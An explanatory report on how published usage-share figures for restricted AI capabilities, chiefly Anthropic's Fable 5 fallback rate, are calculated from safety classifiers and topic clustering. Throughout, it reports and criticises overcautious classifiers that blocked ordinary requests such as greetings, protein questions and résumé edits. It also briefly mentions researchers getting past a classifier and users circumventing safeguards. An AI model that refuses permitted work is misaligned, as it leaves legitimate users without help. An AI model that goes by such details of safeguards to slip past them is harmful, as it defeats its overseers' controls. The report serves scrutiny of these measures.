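# Usage-Share Statistics for Sensitive AI Capabilities: What They Measure and How They Can Be Verified

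## What a usage share is and which figures have been published

A usage share is the fraction of an AI service's use that falls into a stated category, measured in a stated unit over a stated period. AI developers publish usage shares mainly for sensitive subjects such as hacking, biology and mental-health crises. They calculate the figures from their own records, which outsiders normally cannot see, and publish them in launch announcements, help pages and system cards (the long technical documents that accompany a new model). The percentages tend to be small, which a reader may take to mean either that restrictions do little to inconvenience ordinary users or that few people ask for dangerous help.

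The main example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small group of vetted organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version has extra safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that these would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said that "they trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". It also reported that, according to early data, "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all".

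A session usually means one continuous conversation or agent run, though Anthropic did not define the word in the post. A single question about a recipe counts as one session, and so does a coding agent's overnight run with thousands of requests to the model. The safeguards that "trigger" are safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check whether a request or an answer falls into a restricted category. When one triggers, the user gets a notice and a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers in place of Fable, a switch known as the fallback. Anthropic made the safeguards this broad because much advanced work in these fields is dual use, meaning that it is useful to attackers as well as to defenders or researchers. For example, a scan of a program for security holes looks much the same whether the person running it wants to fix the holes or exploit them.

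The two percentages may not be complements, because some sessions could count toward both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that fallback is automatic in the web, desktop and mobile apps, but that the Messages API, which programmers use to send requests, by default blocks the request and gives a reason. A blocked API session has a trigger but no fallback, so read strictly, it belongs in both the "less than 5%" and the "more than 95%". Anthropic probably meant both sentences to describe one quantity, though the wording does not settle it. It is also unclear whose sessions were counted. The figure was published on launch day, so it cannot describe use by the general public, and the early data presumably came from customers and staff who had access before launch.

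### Topic share, trigger share and misuse share

Anthropic has described what the classifiers detect in more than one way. In the launch post they detect "potential misuse"; a few sentences later they detect any request "related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation". (Distillation is the copying of a model by training another one on its answers.) On the first description, 5% would measure bad behaviour. On the second, it would measure subject matter. It measures neither, and three terms help to keep the possibilities apart:

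- The **topic share** is the fraction of use that is about a domain, harmless or not.
- The **trigger share** is the fraction of use in which a safety classifier fires.
- The **misuse share** is the fraction of use that is in fact harmful or prohibited.

The gap between them is clearest in a later post on Fable's cyber safeguards, in which Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four classes. Benign use includes debugging, patching, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. Low-risk dual use includes listing an organisation's publicly reachable systems, or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware development and similar work.

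All four classes count towards the topic share of cybersecurity, but the classifiers aim to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk classes, plus a large fraction of the low-risk class, and to leave benign work alone. The misuse share does not match any of these boundaries. Anthropic says that a legitimate penetration test differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and that a request often contains no reliable evidence of either.

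Some harmless requests trigger the classifiers by design. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to flag a band of requests it knows are likely benign, called the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A false positive (a flagged case that does not belong to the harmful category) may therefore be a classifier error or an intended result of the policy.

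The shares can differ widely. For example, suppose a service handles 1,000 sessions in a day and runs only a cybersecurity classifier.

| Invented sessions | Classifier fires | Classifier stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, real attackers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity, harmless | 22 | 96 | 118 |
| Other subjects | 7 | 873 | 880 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Cybersecurity comes up in 120 of 1,000 sessions, so the topic share is 12%. The classifier flags 30 sessions, a trigger share of 3%. Two sessions belong to attackers, a misuse share of 0.2%, and the classifier flags one of them. The other 29 flagged sessions are harmless: 22 come from security staff and students, and 7 from people whose ordinary programming looked suspicious.

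The shares can also change independently. If the developer widens its safety margin, the trigger share may double even if the users and their requests stay the same. If five more attackers sign up, the misuse share more than triples, while the trigger share rises by at most half a percentage point.

The other two classifiers from the launch post add to this count. If the one for biology and chemistry fires in 18 sessions and the one for distillation in 1, and 2 of those 18 had already set off the cybersecurity classifier, the total is 47 sessions, or 4.7%. The developer can then truthfully announce "less than 5%". It could announce the same thing if cybersecurity accounted for 6 sessions and biology and chemistry for 40.

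The real Fable figure pools cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, so it gives only an upper bound on the trigger share for cybersecurity. It is easy to mistake for the cybersecurity figure because cybersecurity is the only danger Anthropic named in the launch post paragraph where the figure first appears. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) avoided this mistake and listed cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests together.

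There is some reason to think biology made up a good part of the total. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It said users could now expect far fewer interruptions when, for example, they asked about symptoms or lab results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. People ask chatbots about their health far more often than they ask them to write exploits, though the reverse could well be true in a coding tool.

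### The published figures

The most exact number Anthropic gave at the launch concerns a fourth safeguard, which appeared in the original system card but not in the launch post. The company announced that it would limit Fable's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", such as building the data pipelines or designing the chips that companies use to train the largest language models. Fable would still answer, but less well, because the system would rewrite the prompt or adjust the model without users seeing the change.

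On 10 June, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) copied out the passage in which Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Goldman (2026) reported the same 0.03% for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The system card no longer includes the figure. After an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with an ordinary visible fallback and, on 11 June, rewrote the section, which now states only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

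The 0.03% figure for the old, invisible safeguard should not be applied to the new, visible one, which probably catches a larger but unknown share of traffic. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in a second post, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson also warned, in Goldman's article, that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

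OpenAI has described usage shares in words, whereas Anthropic gave numbers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its coding tool Codex, describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from the model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for programmers who use OpenAI's models through the API, gives a similar forecast of "only a small portion of traffic", and neither phrase reports a measurement.

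It is also uncertain what would count as affected traffic. On Codex, OpenAI was still running some checks on whole accounts, and an affected account could get the stronger model back by joining a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions. In the API, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation. A percentage of traffic would not include the requests that the organisation would have sent during that time.

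Other published figures give only a change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The August update to Fable's biology safeguards cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

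| Figure | Unit | Category | Surface (product) | Date | Undefined or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5: triggers in under 5%, no fallback in over 95% | Sessions | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, pooled | Not stated | 9 June 2026 | "Session"; "on average"; whose traffic; the split by category |
| Anthropic, Fable 5: about 0.03%, as quoted by Willison | Traffic, with a second figure for organisations | Frontier model development | Not stated | 9 June 2026, gone from the card since 11 June | Whether traffic means requests, sessions or volume of text |
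| OpenAI: "a very small portion" | Traffic | Suspicious cyber activity | Codex | Undated, for GPT-5.3-Codex | Any number; how rerouted accounts count |
| OpenAI: "only a small portion" | Traffic | Suspicious cyber activity | API | Undated, for GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Any number; how suspended organisations count |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: around 85% less often than on Fable 5 | Interventions | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 2026, at the launch of Opus 5 | The rate on Fable 5 |
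| Anthropic, Fable 5: about 85% fewer | Fallbacks | Biology | All of Anthropic's product surfaces | 7 August 2026 | How fewer fallbacks convert into a share of sessions |
| Axios, on Anthropic's new safeguards: roughly 60% fewer | Interventions per session | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 1 September 2026 | The starting rate; which users |

Few rows in this table can be compared with each other. The 0.03% for work on frontier models is a share of traffic, while the 5% for the other restricted subjects is a share of sessions. Because a single long session can contain a great deal of traffic, these figures don't establish that work on frontier models is over a hundred times rarer. "Interventions per session" is a third measure. If a long coding session used to set off the classifier ten times and now sets it off four times, interventions have fallen by 60%, but the session still counts as one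 in which the safeguards triggered.

The launch figure of "less than 5%" also became outdated quickly, because it describes classifiers that the public used for about three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not give a new percentage when it announced the model's return.

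Every row in the table is a trigger share, a forecast of one, or a change in the number of triggers. Anthropic publishes its evidence of confirmed misuse as case studies. Its threat intelligence report of September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Case studies are better evidence of harm than any classifier count because investigators have looked at what the people involved were doing. But a collection of cases has no denominator, so it cannot yield a share. With one exception, the cases also did not involve Fable or Mythos-class models, so they cannot be used to estimate the misuse share behind the launch figure.

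### What developers argue from the figures, and what critics reply

Developers use these numbers to argue that a restriction causes little disruption. In its launch post, Anthropic gives the percentage directly after admitting that the safeguards catch harmless requests, to soften that admission. Anthropic added that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs "effectively the same as" Mythos 5, and that in the rest the user still gets an answer from a strong model. The company later defended the broad biology classifier on similar grounds, saying the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. OpenAI's phrases appear next to instructions for reporting false positives and serve the same purpose. Neither company offers its figure in these passages as an estimate of how many people are trying to do harm.

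This argument is sound for the average user, but critics mostly reply that the average user is the wrong one to look at. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* calls the "less than 5%" framing incomplete, because a tiny percentage of usage can include the security researchers, chip designers and advanced coding teams who matter most to a frontier AI platform. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made a similar point about the frontier-development safeguard in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that it would affect only a small percentage of users, but his concern was for those users, who help people outside the few leading labs understand and build the technology.

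Anthropic's two figures give this some support. If all the affected traffic, 0.03% of the total, came from 0.1% of organisations, and these were of average size, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their traffic. If they were ten times the average size, it would have affected 3%. Both assumptions about size may be wrong, but under either one the affected share of these organisations' traffic is far larger than 0.03%.

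Benchmark results support the same conclusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the classifier trigger rate on FrontierBench, a set of difficult coding and engineering tasks, was 42% before the release of Opus 5 and 5% with the newer model. Neither test resembles normal traffic, so the results don't contradict the launch figure. But someone whose work resembles FrontierBench would have learned very little from a company-wide average about how often the safeguards would interrupt them.

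Another objection is that a trigger share counts how often the classifiers fire without measuring how often they are right to do so. A 5% share could consist almost wholly of attacks or almost wholly of harmless requests, such as homework. The early evidence leaned towards harmless requests. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic only the month before, praised the model but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions.

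Both sides can be right, since a safeguard may not affect nearly all users and still interfere with a few people's work every day. Breakdowns of the 5% by category and by type of customer would do much to settle the dispute, but the launch post contains neither.

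## How safety classifiers produce a count of flagged sessions

Every trigger share starts with automated decisions about single requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, describes a two-stage system that makes these decisions for cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* described the same two stages at the June launch, so the "less than 5%" figure also comes from this system.

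Suppose an IT administrator using Anthropic's chat app asks Fable 5.1 to list all of her company's servers that are reachable from the internet. As Fable processes her message and the rest of the conversation, it computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. A probe, a small detector that looks for patterns in these numbers, screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity, which very likely includes her request.

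The escalated conversation goes to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. The system uses the outputs of both the classifier and the probe to decide whether to block the request. It probably has two stages to save computation, since the probe reuses numbers that Fable has to compute anyway, whereas running a second language model on every conversation would take much more. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks that its automated testing programs generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the most likely to lead to widespread abuse.

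If the classifier lets the request through, Fable answers and the administrator never learns of the check. If the system blocks it, she sees a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A block can also come partway through Fable's answer.

The cybersecurity probe has nothing to read until Fable has processed the prompt, so a blocked request still belongs in the total of requests that Fable handled, even though the user gets no usable answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that a flagged prompt never reached Fable, which can't be quite right for cybersecurity.

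According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use the API, the response to a blocked request carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a remainder called general harms. If another model then answers, the response names that model and lists every attempt. Because Anthropic's systems already label most refusals by category, the company should be able to split a pooled trigger share the same way without building anything new.

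### Five places to take the count

Suppose the administrator's conversation has 20 requests. The probe escalates the third, fourth and fifth, and the classifier blocks only the fifth. Opus answers that one and also the remaining 15, because the app stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. Fable therefore handles 5 requests, including the blocked one, and Opus answers 16.

| Where the count is taken | What adds one to it | Result for this invented conversation |
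|---|---|---|
| Probe | An escalated request | 3 of the 5 requests that Fable handled |
| Classifier | A blocked request | 1 of the 5 requests that Fable handled |
| Fallback | A switch to another model | 1 switch in 20 requests |
| Answering model | An answer from Opus | 16 of 20 answers |
| Session | A session with at least one block | 1 of 1 session |

Counting what the probe flags would come closest to a topic share, since Anthropic describes the probe as flagging anything cyber related. That count would include plenty of work that nobody wants to block. SC Media, however, describes the probe as screening for signs of misuse, which would make it narrower. Counting what the classifier flags gives a trigger share per request.

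A count of fallbacks misses every block that isn't followed by a switch to another model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked with no fallback. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. API customers get no fallback until they set one up.

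A count of answers from Opus has the opposite problem, because it includes every answer after the switch. If the administrator's last message is "thanks, that's all", Opus answers it, and the harmless message enters the count. Similarly, after a fallback in the API, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so that customers don't pay for attempts that would probably fail again. These later answers carry no fallback marker, because no model declined the requests. In a conversation like the administrator's, an analyst would find one event by counting markers but 16 by counting answers from Opus.

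A single request can inflate the number of blocks by setting off the classifier twice. Anthropic warns that this may happen when a user switches back to Fable, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

The session count ignores such repeats, so it is steadier, but it also treats very different sessions alike. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by a company that sells automated code review, quotes a warning from Anthropic's developer guides about sessions with several agents working in parallel. Only the agent that is refused falls back to Opus, while the others continue with Fable. If one agent in fifty is refused, the whole session counts as flagged, although Fable did nearly all the work.

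Anthropic's launch wording, that the safeguards trigger in a share of sessions, most naturally means sessions with at least one block. No one can calculate any of the other four numbers from that share. It also omits cases where Fable itself declines a dangerous request, as Anthropic trains it to do for some of them, without triggering a classifier.

### What the cyber classifier should block

In July 2026, Anthropic published the detailed rules behind its four categories of cybersecurity work. The categories' ranking depends on how much a skill helps attackers compared with defenders.

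| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; moving from one compromised machine to the next; developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
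| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; studying for a security certificate | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some activities in the prohibited category, such as evading security software or copying data out of a network to test whether anyone notices. It still prohibits them because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks.

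Anthropic also declares several activities out of scope for the cyber classifiers:

- fraud and scams, including social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) that involves no malware
- modifying games and cheating in them
- solving captchas, scraping websites, evading bot detection and automating purchases
- general financial and crypto crime, including theft from digital wallets

Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. A trigger share for cybersecurity therefore covers much less than a share for online crime would. For example, a request to write the sales pitch for a fake investment site falls outside the cybersecurity category, although someone who lost their savings to the site would probably call it a cybercrime.

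### Five ordinary requests

The rules are harder to apply to real sentences than they look in a table. Here are five requests that an office might send in a normal week, each with the categories that a lenient and a strict reader could defend from the published text.

| Request | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 worked, for an exam | Benign: historical vulnerabilities, education | The same |
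| List all our servers that are reachable from the internet | Low-risk: listing public systems | High-risk: the opening step of a penetration test |
| Check this program's source code for security holes | Low-risk: flaws that other tools can find | High-risk: flaws that other models would miss |
| Write a fake phishing email to test our staff | Benign: security awareness training | Prohibited: phishing to deliver malware |
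| Write a test that shows our patched server no longer crashes on this input | Benign: fixing a known vulnerability | High-risk: developing an exploit |

The lenient reader puts none of the five in a category that Anthropic wants to block completely, while the strict reader puts four there. This disagreement doesn't depend on any software error, and it would affect human reviewers checking a sample of flagged sessions as much as it affects the classifier.

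The readers disagree for several reasons. With the phishing email, they can't tell from the message what the sender will do with it. A third reader could even place it out of scope because it is social engineering without malware. With the crash test, the same few lines of code can be used to prove that a repair works on one machine or to break into an unrepaired one.

The source code request is unusual among the five because nobody can reliably classify it in advance. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat a search for vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the same flaws. The classification therefore depends on what the search finds and how capable those other models are at the time. As they improve, the same request moves from high-risk to low-risk.

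For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a rule that is easier to apply: the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but the classifiers still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. Both readers would allow the third request under this rule, so they would disagree on only three of the five requests.

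Anthropic also tries to supply the missing facts by vetting people. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, as of October 2026. The lowest covers defensive work such as incident response, the next covers authorised penetration testing, and the highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. A request for an exploit may therefore be blocked on an ordinary account and answered on a verified one. The programme applies to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and does not list Fable, so when a verified tester moves to Mythos, those sessions drop out of Fable's count. The company is also factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards on Opus 5, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Identical requests from two accounts could then produce different results even if neither user has applied for verification.

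### How the safety margin moves the number

Because of the safety margin, a request, in Anthropic's words, "has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use and includes some benign use. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a safeguard), because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier is still asking for something in the margin.

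A safety classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. The following example uses 10,000 invented requests.

| Danger score | Requests | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 to 79 | 60 | 4 |
| 20 to 49 | 400 | 1 |
| Below 20 | 9,520 | 0 |

If blocking starts at a score of 50, the system flags 80 requests, or 0.8%, and catches 19 of the 20 harmful ones. If it starts at 20, the system flags 480 of the same requests, or 4.8%, and catches all 20. The lower threshold flags six times as many requests, blocking 399 more harmless ones to stop one more harmful one. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the imbalance is realistic. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so lowering the threshold adds mostly harmless requests to the count.

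Anthropic has changed what its classifiers flag several times. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier in response to a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the old one. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts routine coding more often. The share of coding requests that trigger a classifier therefore probably rose that day, even if programmers' habits stayed the same. Anthropic had already relaxed its flagging of biology questions. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the question "What is protein?" no longer triggered a downgrade.

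The best evidence is a test in the system card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic to two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then compared how many of these sessions the safeguards of different models would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Since the sessions were the same each time, the differences came entirely from the safeguards. One weakness of the test is that the language model that picked out the defensive sessions could make errors similar to those of the classifiers being tested.

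Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has a "wider safety margin" and also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. These claims seem to conflict. One explanation is that the rules changed, since a search for flaws in source code no longer has to trigger anything. Another is that Anthropic uses "false positive" in two senses. Its July rules count benign requests in the safety margin as false positives. Its September system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could exclude everything in the margin, because Anthropic blocks those requests on purpose. Readers need to know which definition applies to interpret a falling false positive rate. A session that falls in the margin counts towards the trigger share under both definitions.

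Anthropic's billing rules also give indirect evidence of which classifiers make the most mistakes. Anthropic charges API customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. It charges for refusals involving biology, the development of competing models and the extraction of reasoning, the categories in which it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output are free. This suggests that the cyber classifier was still wrong more often than the other three, by enough to affect billing.

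### The "hello" case

A clear example of a misleading trigger dates from 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report (issue #66657) in the public GitHub repository for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He complained that the classifier fired "on the first turn of essentially every session on my account" (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). In one session, his only input was "hello!", and Claude Code had not yet opened a file or used a tool.

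Hyrax adds that Famulare documented the problem over six consecutive sessions with a bare "hello", and that he traced it to the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every request. This text includes the tool's standing instructions, descriptions of the functions the model can call, and the names of any outside data sources the user has connected. One of his sources had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, which may have resembled a dangerous subject to a classifier for biological weapons. The suspected cause was therefore the biology classifier rather than the cybersecurity one, though both run on the same requests.

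Famulare could not see the classifier's score, so his diagnosis is an inference, but it fits what Anthropic now tells users. The checks cover everything the model reads, and Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that text the user didn't type can trigger them.

Famulare called the change of model a "silent switch", although Anthropic had designed these fallbacks to be visible. Claude Code's logging may partly explain this discrepancy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code logged the switch as a separate event instead of noting it in the text of the answer, and that testers had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus.

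On 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn that the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives for biological research. Claburn had also asked for figures on refusals but did not immediately get an answer. Hyrax's account, from 11 June, does not mention a reply to the bug report.

Other users had similar trouble. Claburn lists a bug report from someone who was refused help with the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Editing a résumé is not cybersecurity work under any of Anthropic's four categories, but the document is full of the field's vocabulary. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, had called the safeguards "deliberately conservative". These complaints can't show how common such errors were, since people rarely file a report when a model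 answers normally.

Ordinary mistakes are scattered across users, but the error in the "hello" case can flag all of one person's sessions because the same fixed text goes out with every request. Famulare's six sessions would have added six to the number of flagged sessions, though none contained a dangerous request or any discussion of biology or hacking. If one account in a hundred had a setup like his and used Fable as often as everyone else, these accounts would add about one percentage point to the trigger share, a fifth of what the launch figure allowed for. Collecting more sessions from the same accounts would not average the error out. A standard correction for classifier errors would not remove it either if the developer had measured the error rate on users' messages alone, without the text its own software sends with them.

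## How topic classification estimates the share of cybersecurity use

A developer can also estimate the topic share by sorting conversations by subject, whether or not they look dangerous, and counting how many concern cybersecurity.

The first step in topic classification is to choose the topics. An analyst can list them in advance, or software can group similar conversations and then name the groups. Anthropic took the second approach with Clio, the system behind its first large public study of how people use Claude.

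### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic could study usage without employees reading the conversations. The main analysis covered one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, from individual users on the free and Pro plans. To see how the system works, suppose one of these users asks Claude to build an online shop and, twenty messages later, asks how to stop attackers from guessing customers' passwords.

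Clio starts with a random sample of either whole conversations or single answers, with the surrounding conversation kept for each answer. Sampling by conversation makes every conversation equally likely to be chosen, while sampling by answer favours long ones. The main analysis sampled by conversation, so the shop owner's conversation was as likely to be chosen as a one-line question.

A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then reads the conversation and extracts features that the paper calls facets. Some are simple counts, such as the number of messages. For others, the model answers a question, such as what task the user wants done. Its summary is limited to two sentences and must omit names and other proper nouns to protect privacy. The shop owner's conversation might become "build an online shop with customer accounts", which omits the password question. The ban on proper nouns may also make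 security topics especially hard to identify, since well-known flaws and hacking tools have names.

Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into a preset number of clusters, *k*. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, repeating the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues kept their values of *k* secret because abusers could use them to work out how much they could do before their activity formed a visible cluster.

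A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then names the cluster. It also assigns each cluster to exactly one broader category, even if several would fit. For privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

The whole process cost an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so expense is not a serious obstacle to measuring how much use involves a sensitive subject.

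Willison listed the ten largest categories that Clio found, and cybersecurity was not among them. Web and mobile app development came first with 10.4% of conversations, cloud infrastructure and related work had 3.9%, and data analysis came tenth with 3.5%. If Clio created a separate category for cybersecurity, it held at most 3.5% of conversations. But security questions could be scattered through the app development and cloud infrastructure categories, so the true share could be higher.

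### What the 94% accuracy test covered

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, each on one of 20 known subjects, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the subjects. The researchers then gave it the 20 subject names, and it assigned each cluster to one. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing.

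This is good evidence that Clio could measure large, distinct subjects, but cybersecurity is harder to measure. Each subject in the test averaged about 5% of the conversations, so the result is little evidence of how well Clio would measure a subject with a 0.5% share. Claude wrote each conversation to fit a single subject, so the test did not deliberately include mixed ones like the shop owner's. The researchers also gave Clio the correct list of subjects, whereas in normal use it must create its own categories and may never create one for cybersecurity.

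Accuracy fell to 84% in a second test, which covered 18 worrying subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations, and partly to overlap between the subjects. Cybersecurity poses a similar problem because it overlaps with programming and network administration.

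Even a modest error rate can be large compared with a small domain's share of use. If 2% of conversations were about cybersecurity and 6% of all conversations were misclassified, there would be three misclassified conversations for every one about cybersecurity.

Human reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. A summary would therefore probably omit a harmless question about passwords, while a request for an exploit might determine the label for the whole conversation. The first error would lower the measured cybersecurity share and the second would raise it, and the review does not show which effect is larger.

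### What has changed since 2024

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Their studies covered how people collaborate with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time coding agents save, so none was designed to measure cybersecurity use.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between clusters may be random. It recommends measuring how common something is with categorical classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Clusters are better for learning what each category contains.

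Anthropic's instructions to the naming model slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harm, and according to the appendix, a name can sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster. For example, a cluster called "develop software exploits" might consist mostly of classroom exercises.

In the three studies, Anthropic redacted or removed clusters covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations before outside researchers saw them. Some of this material described how users got around safeguards. If cybersecurity makes up only a few per cent of use, the altered or missing clusters could cover as many conversations as the whole domain. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will remove more of the rare subjects.

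Anthropic's main series of usage studies, the Economic Index, has changed as well. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that sorts conversations into more than 30 types of output. The new classifier does little to help find security work, since a penetration test report would presumably count as a document and an exploit as code.

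### Where cybersecurity lands in other taxonomies

Besides clustering conversations, the Economic Index matches them to a ready-made list of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. The list contains about 20,000 tasks from over 900 occupations. These occupations include information security analysts, whose tasks seem like a natural starting point for estimating the share of cybersecurity use.

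The main text of the June 2026 report doesn't give a share for cybersecurity use. Anthropic also releases data behind the index, and a copy on the data-sharing site Baselight has fields for O\*NET tasks and request clusters at three levels of detail. An outsider could add up the usage for information security analysts' tasks, but the total would be hard to interpret.

Many O\*NET tasks combine several activities. For example, one task for information security analysts covers both encrypting data transmissions and setting up firewalls. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used* that it is often hard to tell which part of such a task applies in a given situation, so they split the tasks into smaller activities.

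Much security work also falls under other occupations. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a security hole is doing a software developer's job, and O\*NET lists penetration testers separately from security analysts. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of use in February 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much of the coding was security work. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio and found several clusters of security-related programming questions, but only because they were looking for harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged by mistake. They did not report how large these clusters were.

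Each task can also account for a very small share of use. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, so the others averaged about 0.025% each. Several security tasks of that size would together make up only a fraction of a per cent, and a privacy minimum could remove some of them.

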